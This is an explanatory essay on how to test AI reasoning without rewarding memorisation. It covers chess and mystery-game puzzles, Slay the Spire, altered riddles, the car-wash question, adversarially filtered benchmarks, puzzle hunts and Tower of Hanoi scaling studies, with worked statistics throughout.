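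People also do worse when the rules change. A chess master would make more mistakes if the knights and bishops were swapped, but that wouldn't show that the master had relied only on memory. Testers therefore need to know how much people's performance drops under the same change before treating a model's drop as unusual.

Some tests called "counterfactual" keep the game's rules the same. In Fan and colleagues' counterfactual revision test, the game gives a false answer to the model's second question and corrects it on the next turn. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell from 74.2% to 57.6%, and GPT-5.4's from 49.2% to 36.7%. These large drops measure how well a model abandons a conclusion after losing the evidence for it, which has little to do with whether it remembers the game.

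### New positions in an old game

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) keeps the rules of chess but uses new positions. A program plays the first six moves for each side at random. With about 20 legal moves per turn, those twelve turns can go in roughly 4,000 trillion ways, far more than the number of recorded games. Stockfish, a chess engine much stronger than any human, then plays out the game at a randomly chosen skill level.

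Afterward, Stockfish at full strength searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards those where the best move captures an undefended piece, or takes a valuable piece with a less valuable one, because such moves are usually obvious. This leaves about one position for every five games, and the benchmark contains 100 of them. The model receives each position as a line of text and has to give the best move. Chess positions typically have around 30 legal moves, so random guessing would score about 3%.

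Epoch AI gave five players 20 puzzles each as a human baseline, and they scored between 40% and 75%. Their scores didn't closely follow their ratings. Players rated 2400 and 2035 both scored 75%, while one rated 2265 scored 50%. The baseline is rough because, with only 20 puzzles, a score of 75% has a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. The players' puzzles were also harder than average, since models scored 5.4 points lower on them than on the full set.

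In December 2025, no frontier model reached 40% on the full set, so even the best scored below all five players. That comparison is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 all came out later. Some of the early scores may also have been too low. Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, found in October 2026 that several Claude configurations often used up their budget without submitting a move, which Epoch AI had scored as wrong. In the version Epoch AI released that month, a model that runs out of budget has to give its best move at once. Epoch AI describes the new scores as broadly similar to the old ones, so the problem probably had little effect overall.

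Because the positions are new, a model can't recall the answers, but it can still use what it learned about chess in training, including the standard tactics behind many of these moves. Epoch AI has also published the program that generates the puzzles, so a developer could produce millions of similar ones and train a model on them. The model would then score well on this benchmark without memorising any of its positions, and the score would be weaker evidence of its general reasoning ability.

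Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) makes this kind of preparation harder by keeping the game secret. It consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and a program again selects positions with a single best move. Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, examples or transcripts.

The secrecy applies to developers, but the model still sees the position. If it recognises the game, it can use whatever it has read about it, so Mystery Game Puzzles controls better for special preparation than for ordinary knowledge. The secrecy also means that outsiders can't check the puzzles for mistakes the way Generality Labs checked the chess puzzles.

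A model may score lower on the mystery game than on chess simply because the mystery game is harder, so a comparison between models gives better evidence of whether a developer trained for chess. Suppose two models score the same on the mystery game, but one scores 30 points higher on chess. Both models faced the same puzzles, so the difficulty of the games can't explain the gap. The developer of the stronger chess model may have trained it specially for chess, although the model could also have picked up more chess from ordinary text.

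### A sequel as a control

Slay the Spire takes hundreds of decisions, whereas a chess puzzle takes one move. In SpireClimb, which Epoch AI's Benjamin Ou and Simon Chen published in October 2026, models playing the game also have to click the right things on the screen. Epoch AI reports that in six months, frontier models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players.

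Bad luck with the cards can't explain most of these losses, because top players win most of their runs and the Amber Eye engine won 90 out of 100. But the engine could examine about 262,000 positions before each move. It also received the state of the game directly, so the gap between it and the language models may come partly from the models having to read and operate the screen.

Ou and Chen were concerned that the models might owe their success to years of guides to the original game, so they also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting, more than in the original. But the sequel's hardest setting is easier, and top human players win about 95% of runs there, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better.

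The human results give a rough correction for the difference in difficulty. In the Rasch model, making a game easier multiplies every player's odds of winning by the same factor. Top players' odds rise from 85:15 in the original to 95:5 in the sequel, a factor of about 3.4. Multiplying Astra's odds in the original by that factor predicts a win rate of about 41% in the sequel, compared with its actual 35%.

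The six-point shortfall might mean that Astra benefited from knowing more about the original, but it is too small to be good evidence of that. If top players won 93% of runs in the sequel instead of 95%, the predicted rate for Astra would be 32%, and it would have done slightly better than expected. Even with 100 runs, a win rate of 35% has a standard error of almost 5 points. Human players have also had much less time to learn the sequel than the original, so the calculation tests whether the change of game hurt Astra more than it hurt them.

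The sequel is therefore good evidence that Astra's results don't come entirely from memory of the original, and Epoch AI draws a similar conclusion. It can't rule out a modest contribution from memory, because Astra appeared about six months after the sequel and could have learned from early guides to it. Testing a model whose training ended before March would avoid this problem. *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2* (2026) describes an informal attempt, in which Claude played the newly released game at a cost of $100.

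Even then, the model would have useful knowledge, because the sequel keeps much of the original's design. Players still draw cards, spend limited energy to play them, and choose a route across a branching map, so advice about building a deck for the first game probably helps in the second. To remove that advantage, researchers would need a game invented for the test.

Early results on the sequel also show that a new game can make models look weaker than they are. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, frontier models tested in five setups won no games at the lowest difficulty, where human players overall win 16% of the time. The AgenticSTS research project then used a harness that rebuilds the prompt for each decision, so the model doesn't have to read a growing log of the game. Its agent won 3 games out of 10, and 6 out of 10 after the researchers added a library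 of tactical advice.

With only ten games per setup, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 wins more than a third of the time, so it is uncertain whether the advice helped. But even three wins show that language models can win the game. The harness probably caused at least some of the earlier failures, though a tester who had seen only those zeros might have concluded that models couldn't play without years of guides to draw on.

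## Writing riddles that cannot be answered from memory

Changing a rule also works with famous riddles, as it does with chess when the knights and bishops are swapped. The tester changes one condition so that the answer found all over the internet becomes wrong. A riddle takes only one prompt to run, and a person can check the answer by hand.

### One riddle in five versions

In the best-known river-crossing puzzle, a farmer has to take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The boat has room for the farmer and one of the three. If the farmer isn't there, the wolf will eat the goat and the goat will eat the cabbage. The shortest solution takes seven crossings.

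Now suppose the boat has room for the farmer and two of the three. The farmer takes the wolf and the cabbage across, comes back alone and fetches the goat, which makes three crossings. This version is easier, so added difficulty can't explain why a model answers "seven".

That wrong answer could still have several causes, and the tester needs other versions of the riddle to tell them apart. One is the original. Another is a neutral rewording, in which the boat is painted green and nothing else changes. A third is the altered riddle with a note that every condition is intended. The last is the altered riddle in disguise, with a technician moving three chemicals through an airlock. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of answers:

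| If the model... | Original | Neutral rewording | Altered | Altered, with note | Altered, in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| works the puzzle out | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| recites the famous answer, but could work it out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| assumes a typing error | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| recites the famous answer and can't work it out | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | wrong |
| gets confused by any change of wording | 7 | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable | unreliable |
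| expects a trick in every riddle | unreliable | unreliable | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Real results are messier, so the tester needs repeated runs and many riddles before a pattern means much.

Some changes to well-known riddles work badly. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers a switch. Switching wins two times out of three. If the host instead opens one of the other two doors at random and happens to reveal a goat, switching wins only half the time. For example, if the contestant picked door 1 and the host opened door 3, the car is equally likely to be behind door 1 or door 2, because the chance of reaching this point is 1/3 × 1/2, or 1/6, in each case.

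But switching doesn't lower the chance of winning either, so a model that recites "switch" hasn't given bad advice. The tester would have to ask for the probability. Even then the model might answer from memory, because people have written about this variant too.

Changing a riddle can also make it harder, which again makes a failure difficult to explain. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) describes a river crossing with a 60 kg passenger, a raft that carries 70 kg and a dove that provides 5 kg of lift when held. The textbook solution no longer works, but the solver also has to handle five interacting constraints, so a model could fail this version without remembering the original. The added difficulty suits GIM, which aims to test whether models can combine several kinds of reasoning, but it wouldn't suit a test of recall. Good items also take a lot of work, and each of GIM's 820 problems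 took about 11 person-hours to write and check.

### Altered riddles in 2026

The clearest recent evidence comes from *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 pairs of riddles. Each pair has an original riddle and an altered version. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. Each model answered every riddle ten times. The models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered riddles, while people scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

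Memory seems to explain much of the pattern in the models' results. When the researchers gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle, one model completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word. When a model remembered a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. A general weakness at riddles wouldn't produce opposite effects on the two versions.

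The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers excluded answers from participants who already knew the riddle. The remaining participants had no famous answer to resist. People who do have a familiar answer in mind make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, even though they know it was Noah's ark. A fairer baseline would use people who know the original riddles.

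The models also answered with extended reasoning turned off, so the results are weak evidence of how frontier models perform at their best settings. Even without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 91% across both versions, so by early 2026 at least one model could usually detect the change.

In early 2025, extended reasoning often made models worse at altered puzzles. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, changed classic puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% with extended reasoning off and 53% with it on. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 68% to 37%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66% either way. In one puzzle, the rabbits from the Fibonacci problem are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model reinterpreted "permanently" as "temporarily" and worked out the usual sequence. These models are now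 several generations old.

### When a model suspects a typing error

Someone who asks about a farmer's boat with room for two may have misremembered the riddle, and a helpful assistant might reasonably answer the question the person probably meant to ask. A "wrong" answer would then show only that the model misjudged the user's intention. Many of Fascendini and colleagues' altered riddles can encourage this reading because they still end by asking how the situation is possible, which suggests that something needs explaining.

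Jang and colleagues found that some models decided the question must contain a typo or a translation mistake and then solved the familiar problem instead. One model treated the sentence "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" as a typo.

To check how much this mattered, the researchers used three different wordings to tell Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no typing errors and that it should follow the conditions as written. This closed only a small part of the gap between altered and unaltered problems. On altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy rose from 30% to between 36% and 43%, compared with 73% on the unaltered versions. On a second set, it rose from 31% to between 32% and 41%, compared with 86% on the unaltered versions.

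The size of that gain roughly measures how often the model took the change for a typo. The measure is rough because the note also prompts the model to read more carefully, which might help a model that had simply overlooked the change, and because a model that took the change for a typo may disregard the note.

The disguised version is a stronger control because it contains no famous riddle for the model to restore. If a model solves the airlock puzzle but fails the altered farmer puzzle, it can do the reasoning, but something in the familiar story causes it to fail. The tester can also ask the model to state the boat's capacity before answering, or to point out any suspected mistake and then answer the question as written. Either request shows whether the model detected the condition.

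An altered riddle may also have more than one good answer. One of Fascendini and colleagues' original riddles describes a number that, when added to itself and multiplied by 4, gives the same number. The answer is zero. The altered version divides by 2 instead, so every number works, and zero is still correct. The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answers, but after seeing cases like this they also accepted other valid answers. The pattern held under both scoring rules.

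*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. If a model gave an unintended but valid answer while the variants were being written, the researchers reworded the puzzle to rule that answer out. Leading models of the time solved nearly all the original puzzles but far fewer of the variants.

### What happened to earlier trick questions

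Several sets of trick questions became well known in 2024. In *Misguided Attention*, the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024) collected slight variations on famous riddles and thought experiments. In one, the runaway trolley is heading for five people who are already dead. The collection was last updated in May 2025, before any of today's frontier models existed.

Marianna Nezhurina and colleagues' *Alice in Wonderland* used a single short question: if Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does each brother have? The answer is two, because Alice is also their sister. Most models of the time failed, and the same model's success rate could vary widely when only the numbers changed. A model that understood the family relationships should have done about equally well with any small numbers.

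GSM-Symbolic, from researchers at Apple, generated new versions of school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. Some versions also included an irrelevant clause. One problem about counting kiwis mentioned that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such clauses lowered scores by up to 65%. The clause doesn't change the correct answer, so it tests distraction rather than recall. A version of the typing-error objection also applies, since problems in school textbooks seldom mention a number for no reason.

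SimpleBench has lasted longer. Its questions cover space and time, social situations and verbal tricks, and require no specialist knowledge. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions with six options each, and each model answers them five times. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 76.4%, according to SimpleBench. The project's website, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists scores of 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for people.

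That title may already be out of date. The website Tabbit reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scores 86.6% on the leaderboard, about six questions better than the human average. That average comes from only nine people, who answered some of the questions, so the gap is too small to show that the model is better. The best models now do about as well as ordinary people on SimpleBench, so it no longer shows a clear limit on what they can do.

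### The car wash

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four said to walk, although the car has to be there to be washed. The models seem to have applied the familiar rule of thumb that people walk short distances. They can't have been reciting the answer to a riddle, because the question has no famous original.

Opper, a company that sells access to AI models, asked 53 of them whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 11 correctly said to drive when asked once, but only five did so in all of ten further runs. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% said to drive. Perplexity's Sonar said to drive in its first run, but for a bizarre reason. It argued that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes more pollution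 than the drive. In the next ten runs it gave much the same argument but concluded each time that it was better to walk.

A model could also get this question right by always choosing to drive. To rule that out, *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs each question with a nearly identical one in which the hidden condition doesn't apply. Someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card, for instance, can walk. The paper's benchmark, CORE-100, has 100 such pairs, and human raters confirmed that each edit reverses the sensible choice. In one pair, the edit replaces a heavy couch with a lamp.

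Their main measure, selectivity, is

*S* = *p*_A − *p*_R

where *p*_A is how often a model chooses the cautious option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and *p*_R is how often it does so when the condition is absent. A perfect model scores 1. A model that always drives gets every question of the usual kind right and scores 0.

Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly every time the condition applied, but it chose the cautious option 18% of the time when the condition didn't apply, for a selectivity of 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The best of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 0.88, slightly above the raters' 0.87. The raters' score is inflated because the researchers kept only items on which the raters mostly agreed.

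CORE-100 also includes the neutral rewording. One version adds a clause stating the hidden condition, for example that the couch is too heavy to carry. Another adds a clause of similar length describing the colour of the couch's cover. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference to any model, while stating the condition helped mainly the models that had been missing it. Changes in wording alone therefore don't explain these failures.

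The original weakness was still there in July 2026. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with at least 92% for other kinds of hidden condition. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they said to drive only 46% of the time on average. None of the ten was a Claude Fable or GPT-6 model, so this limit too may have changed since.

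Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash for seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. The models leaned more toward driving as the distance grew, just as they did when the destination was a coffee shop. Six of them favoured walking at short range and switched to driving at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, chose driving at every distance. But it only weakly favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so its correct answer at the car wash came partly from a general leaning toward driving.

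The prompt also matters a lot. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 runs with a structured reasoning prompt called STAR. When the same instructions were part of longer prompts from a working product, it was right in none of 20 runs with one prompt and six of 20 with another. In *I want to wash my car*, Opper also asked whether to walk or "take my car", which practically gives the answer away, and all six models got it right.

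Scoring can go wrong too. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers after telling it the hidden condition. On questions where the condition no longer applied, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. Given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings.

The car-wash question is no longer a good test. A discussion of it on the forum Hacker News drew 943 comments, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), so the answer is probably in newer models' training data. The paired questions help detect memorisation, because a model that has memorised "drive" will get the gift-card version wrong.

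### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Many trick questions become well known because a model failed them, and some benchmarks consist entirely of questions chosen this way. In this method, called adversarial filtering, researchers test candidate questions on current models and keep only those the models get wrong. This produces a hard test quickly but makes the models look weaker than they are.

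Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each question in a set. The researchers ask each question once and keep only those it fails. Its score on the remaining questions is 0%, because they removed every question it solved. If they run the same model on the remaining questions again, it will score about 50% without having improved.

A realistic pool contains questions of varying difficulty. Imagine 1,000 candidates, of which the model solves 400 with 90% probability, 400 with 50% probability and 200 never. After one attempt at each, about 40, 200 and 200 remain. On a rerun the model should solve 36 of the first group and 100 of the second, or 31% of the 440. In general, if *p* is the chance that the model solves a question and the researchers keep only questions it fails *k* times in a row, the expected score on a rerun is

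E[*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*] / E[(1 − *p*)^*k*]

where E is the average over all the candidates. Requiring three failures in this example cuts the rerun score to about 10%. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the formula reduces to 1/(*k* + 2), so a single failure gives 33% and three failures give 20%.

Wunderlich's results show the same effect for models rather than questions. The 42 models that failed the first run got 24 of their next 420 answers right (about 6%), and the 11 that passed it got 82 of their next 110 right (about 75%). The first run alone would have put these success rates at 0% and 100%, which are poor estimates for both groups.

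Filtering also affects comparisons between models. If two equally able models fail different questions, and researchers keep only the questions that one of them failed, that model will look much worse than the other. A fair comparison requires models that were not used for filtering. Researchers should also report how many candidate questions they discarded, because 440 failures among 1,000 candidates is a much higher failure rate than 440 among 100,000.

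Humanity's Last Exam is the best-known benchmark built this way. It has 2,500 questions from specialists in mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write a question that several frontier models would fail. About 13,000 succeeded, and those questions went on to human reviewers. When the exam came out in early 2025, the best models scored below 10%. The filter had guaranteed low scores for the models used in it, so those first results were weak evidence of how much expert knowledge these models lacked.

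The later rise in scores is better evidence, because newer models were not used in the filtering. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* reports a gain of 30 percentage points in one year. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* listed scores of 55.5% for Claude Fable 5 and 54.9% for Claude Opus 5, effectively a tie.

The highest achievable score on the exam is unknown because some of its answers are wrong. Adversarial filtering, which keeps the questions that a model fails, makes wrong answers more common. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly will appear to fail, and the question will be kept. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong keys, and a model solves 80% of the rest. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. Reviewers then have to find the faulty ones among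 questions that are difficult even for specialists.

In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology. The exam's makers reviewed such subjects themselves and put the figure nearer 18%. *HLE-Verified* (2026) covers the whole exam. Its reviewers confirmed 668 questions as correct and repaired another 1,143, which leaves 689 in neither group. The repairs include faulty explanations as well as wrong answers, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answers. Where the question or its answer had been wrong, models scored 30 to 40 points higher after the repair, so many of their apparent failures on those questions were due to errors in the exam.

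Researchers can go beyond filtering by rewriting the questions that a model gets right. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used this method to build SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests with an impossible premise, such as using a lighter 50 metres underwater. If a model detected the impossible premise, a program disguised it better and tested the request again. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time. The researchers say they built the set to expose weaknesses, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models make such mistakes in everyday use.

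SaliTrap's ranking also depends on a strict scoring rule. A model fails if it points out the problem but then provides the requested plan anyway. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did that on 44% of requests and avoided the trap on only 27%. But it missed the problem altogether on 28.6% of requests, compared with 31.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, so the two models are about equally good at noticing an impossible premise.

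### Puzzle hunts

In a puzzle hunt, teams solve puzzles that come without instructions. A page might show a grid, some pictures and a strange title, and the solvers have to work out what to do with them. The answer is usually a single word or phrase, which makes it easy to check and hard to guess. Hunt writers try to make each puzzle new, so a model can't rely on a standard method.

EnigmaEval collects puzzles from eight sources, from beginners' events to the MIT Mystery Hunt. According to Wang, Lee and colleagues, each puzzle typically takes a skilled team hours or days. The hard puzzles require at least five complex steps, with few chances to check progress along the way. Models receive either the original document or a human transcription of it into text and images, which helps testers distinguish poor reasoning from trouble reading the page. A program checks only the final answer against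 the official one, so a nearly complete solution gets no credit.

As of October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Scale Labs' *EnigmaEval* leaderboard with 39.3% (±2.8 points). GPT-5.6 Sol had 37.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 36.8%, too close to rank with confidence. The leaderboard didn't yet include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Epoch AI says frontier models still score near zero on the hard puzzles, though that description may predate the latest results.

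These low scores don't come from a lack of skill at mysteries in general. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) tested models on a detective game in which players read the evidence and answer questions about the case. During 2025, models went from the bottom quarter of human players to about the top 5%. The game states its questions, whereas puzzle hunt solvers often have to work out what the question is. Puzzle hunts also rely heavily on images and layout, so EnigmaEval can't show how much of the difficulty comes from finding the question.

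Scoring partial solutions gives a better idea of where models get stuck. *PuzzleWorld* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) broke the solutions to 667 puzzles into steps and measured how far each model got. The best model solved 18% of the puzzles but got through 40% of the steps on average. It did about as well as people who had never done a puzzle hunt, and much worse than people who had tried one or two. Each human group had only nine people, with four puzzles per person.

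EnigmaEval's puzzles are originals with published solutions, and the complete dataset has been public since July 2026. A model's training data might therefore include the answers, which will make future high scores harder to interpret. But organisers keep writing new puzzle hunts. Puzzled Pint, the source of PuzzleWorld's puzzles, releases a set every month, and some of its local events record how long teams take. A tester who runs a model as soon as a set comes out gets new puzzles and a human baseline from the same week.

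## Puzzles whose difficulty rises by steps

Puzzle hunts take people a long time to write, but a computer program can produce a logic puzzle almost instantly, at whatever size the tester chooses. The tester starts with puzzles that a model nearly always solves, makes them larger one step at a time and records the accuracy at each size. The resulting difficulty curve shows where the model begins to fail and how quickly its accuracy falls, whereas a fixed test gives only a single score.

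*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses generated puzzles of increasing size because a high score on a fixed benchmark may reflect contamination or a large budget rather than good reasoning. A tester can change only the size of the puzzles and keep the rules and the budget the same. When models improve, the tester can add a larger size instead of writing a new benchmark.

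### How small errors add up

Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Before moving the largest disc, the player has to move all the others to the spare peg, and afterward move them back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *N* discs need 2^*N* − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten discs.

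Suppose a model gets each move right with probability *p* and never recovers from a mistake. It then solves the whole puzzle with probability *p*^(2^*N* − 1):

| Discs | Moves | 99% right per move | 99.9% right per move | 99.99% right per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

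Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so it roughly squares the success rate. A model that succeeds 90% of the time will succeed 81% with one more disc, then 66%, 43%, 19% and 3% with each further disc. On a graph this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the error rate per move stays the same.

The same formula gives the number of moves at which a model succeeds half the time, ln 0.5 / ln *p*. This is 69 moves at 99% accuracy per move, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Cutting the error rate per move tenfold therefore lets a model complete a sequence ten times as long, which adds only about three discs. Plotting success against the number of discs can make a large improvement look small.

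### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of *n* checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

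The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, all long since replaced. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. On small puzzles, models that reasoned at length did no better than versions that answered directly. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs.

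The models also began to reason less near the point of collapse, although they had plenty of their token budget left. The effect was strongest in o3-mini. Even when the models were given the solution method and only had to follow it, they failed at about the same puzzle size. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed problem-solving skills that carried over to harder puzzles.

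Claude 3.7 Sonnet's moves must have become less reliable on longer puzzles, because a constant error rate doesn't fully explain these results. With ten discs, the first wrong move typically came around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, the model should solve five-disc puzzles 73% of the time, but it solved them almost every time.

The paper also found that models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 discs but got past move 100 with 10, which the researchers saw as inconsistent. Chance could explain individual runs like these. If a model had a 1% chance of error on each move, 39% of runs would go wrong within 50 moves and 37% would get past 100. However, a difference that held on average across 25 runs would need another explanation.

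### Replies to the paper

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argued that the test's design caused the collapse. One objection was that some answers were too long for some models to write out. Each move takes about 10 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), so a puzzle with 13 discs needs about 82,000 tokens. Two of the main models had a limit of 64,000. Apple's researchers later removed all puzzles with more than 12 discs.

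The token limit can't explain a collapse at eight discs, where the list of moves needs only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that the models failed well before reaching the limit, and suggested that they were cutting their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But a shortened answer would list correct moves and end too soon, whereas Apple's program found wrong moves, typically around move 40 or 50 of the 255. Shortened answers may explain some of the failures, and perhaps some of the drop in reasoning, but probably not most of the collapse.

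The objection about River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, so the models had failed at an impossible task. The revised paper uses only smaller sizes and notes that models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 crossings, so the conclusion about that puzzle still holds. But the mistake shows why a generator needs a solver to confirm that each puzzle can be solved.

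Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs, instead of the 32,767 moves. Several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did this with high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen reports too few trials to estimate a success rate reliably. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the program is well known and probably in the training data, so writing it is weak evidence of reasoning. That is a fair point, but it also weakens their own test, because if a model already knows the method, listing the moves mostly tests whether it can follow the steps without making mistakes.

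The researchers ruled out one source of errors. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, and a long answer gives them more chances to pick a bad one. When they turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy still collapsed, at eight discs rather than nine. With the randomness on, the model solved 18.2% of eight-disc puzzles.

### Planning and execution

Later research separated working out a plan from carrying it out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of common words, each with a number attached. On each turn, the models received words from the list and had to add their numbers to a running total. This takes no planning, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Yet when models had to answer without reasoning first, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models they tested, had a below 50% chance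 of getting every total right through the 15th turn.

The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. The more wrong answers they included, the worse the model did on turn 100. This didn't happen with models that reasoned before each answer, even when all the earlier answers were wrong.

They also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If each model's error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps, Claude one in 1,900 and Gemini one in 540. All three would have scored above 99.8% on a test of single additions, so an ordinary benchmark would not have revealed the eighteenfold difference between the highest and lowest error rates.

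Raju and Netrapalli (2026) returned to Tower of Hanoi in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*. They asked models for the first *c* moves of a ten-disc puzzle, with the discs labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would be wrong. They also supplied a method for working out which disc to move by writing the move's number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves.

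Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew. A constant error rate fitted the results poorly, so the researchers proposed that small inaccuracies build up inside the model and cause a wrong answer once they cross a threshold. In a simple case of their formula,

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(*rc*²))

where *r* measures how noisy the model is. Compare two models that both succeed half the time at 100 moves, one following this formula and the other with a constant error rate. At 25 moves the first succeeds almost every time and the second 84% of the time. At 200 moves the first succeeds 16% of the time and the second 25%. The new formula gives a flat stretch followed by a steeper fall, which could explain how Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so well with 31 moves and so badly with 255.

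A good fit doesn't prove that this happens inside the models. The formula also failed completely on ordinary addition for one of the three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it worked once the researchers made the model follow a fixed method. Still, the Hanoi result is good evidence that accuracy can collapse without any failure of planning, because the models had nothing to plan.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed that a puzzle's length needn't be a barrier. They solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Their harness requested one move at a time. Each request contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, but no earlier moves. The harness discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, counted each remaining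 answer as a vote, and repeated the request until one answer was three votes ahead of any other.

If a model is right with probability *p* and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins the vote with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

where *k* is the required lead. With *p* at 99.9%, a model without voting would have essentially no chance of completing the puzzle, about 1 in 10^456. A lead of two votes raises the chance to 35%, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. This only works if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In a trial of 10,000 positions run twice, no position went wrong both times, although one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

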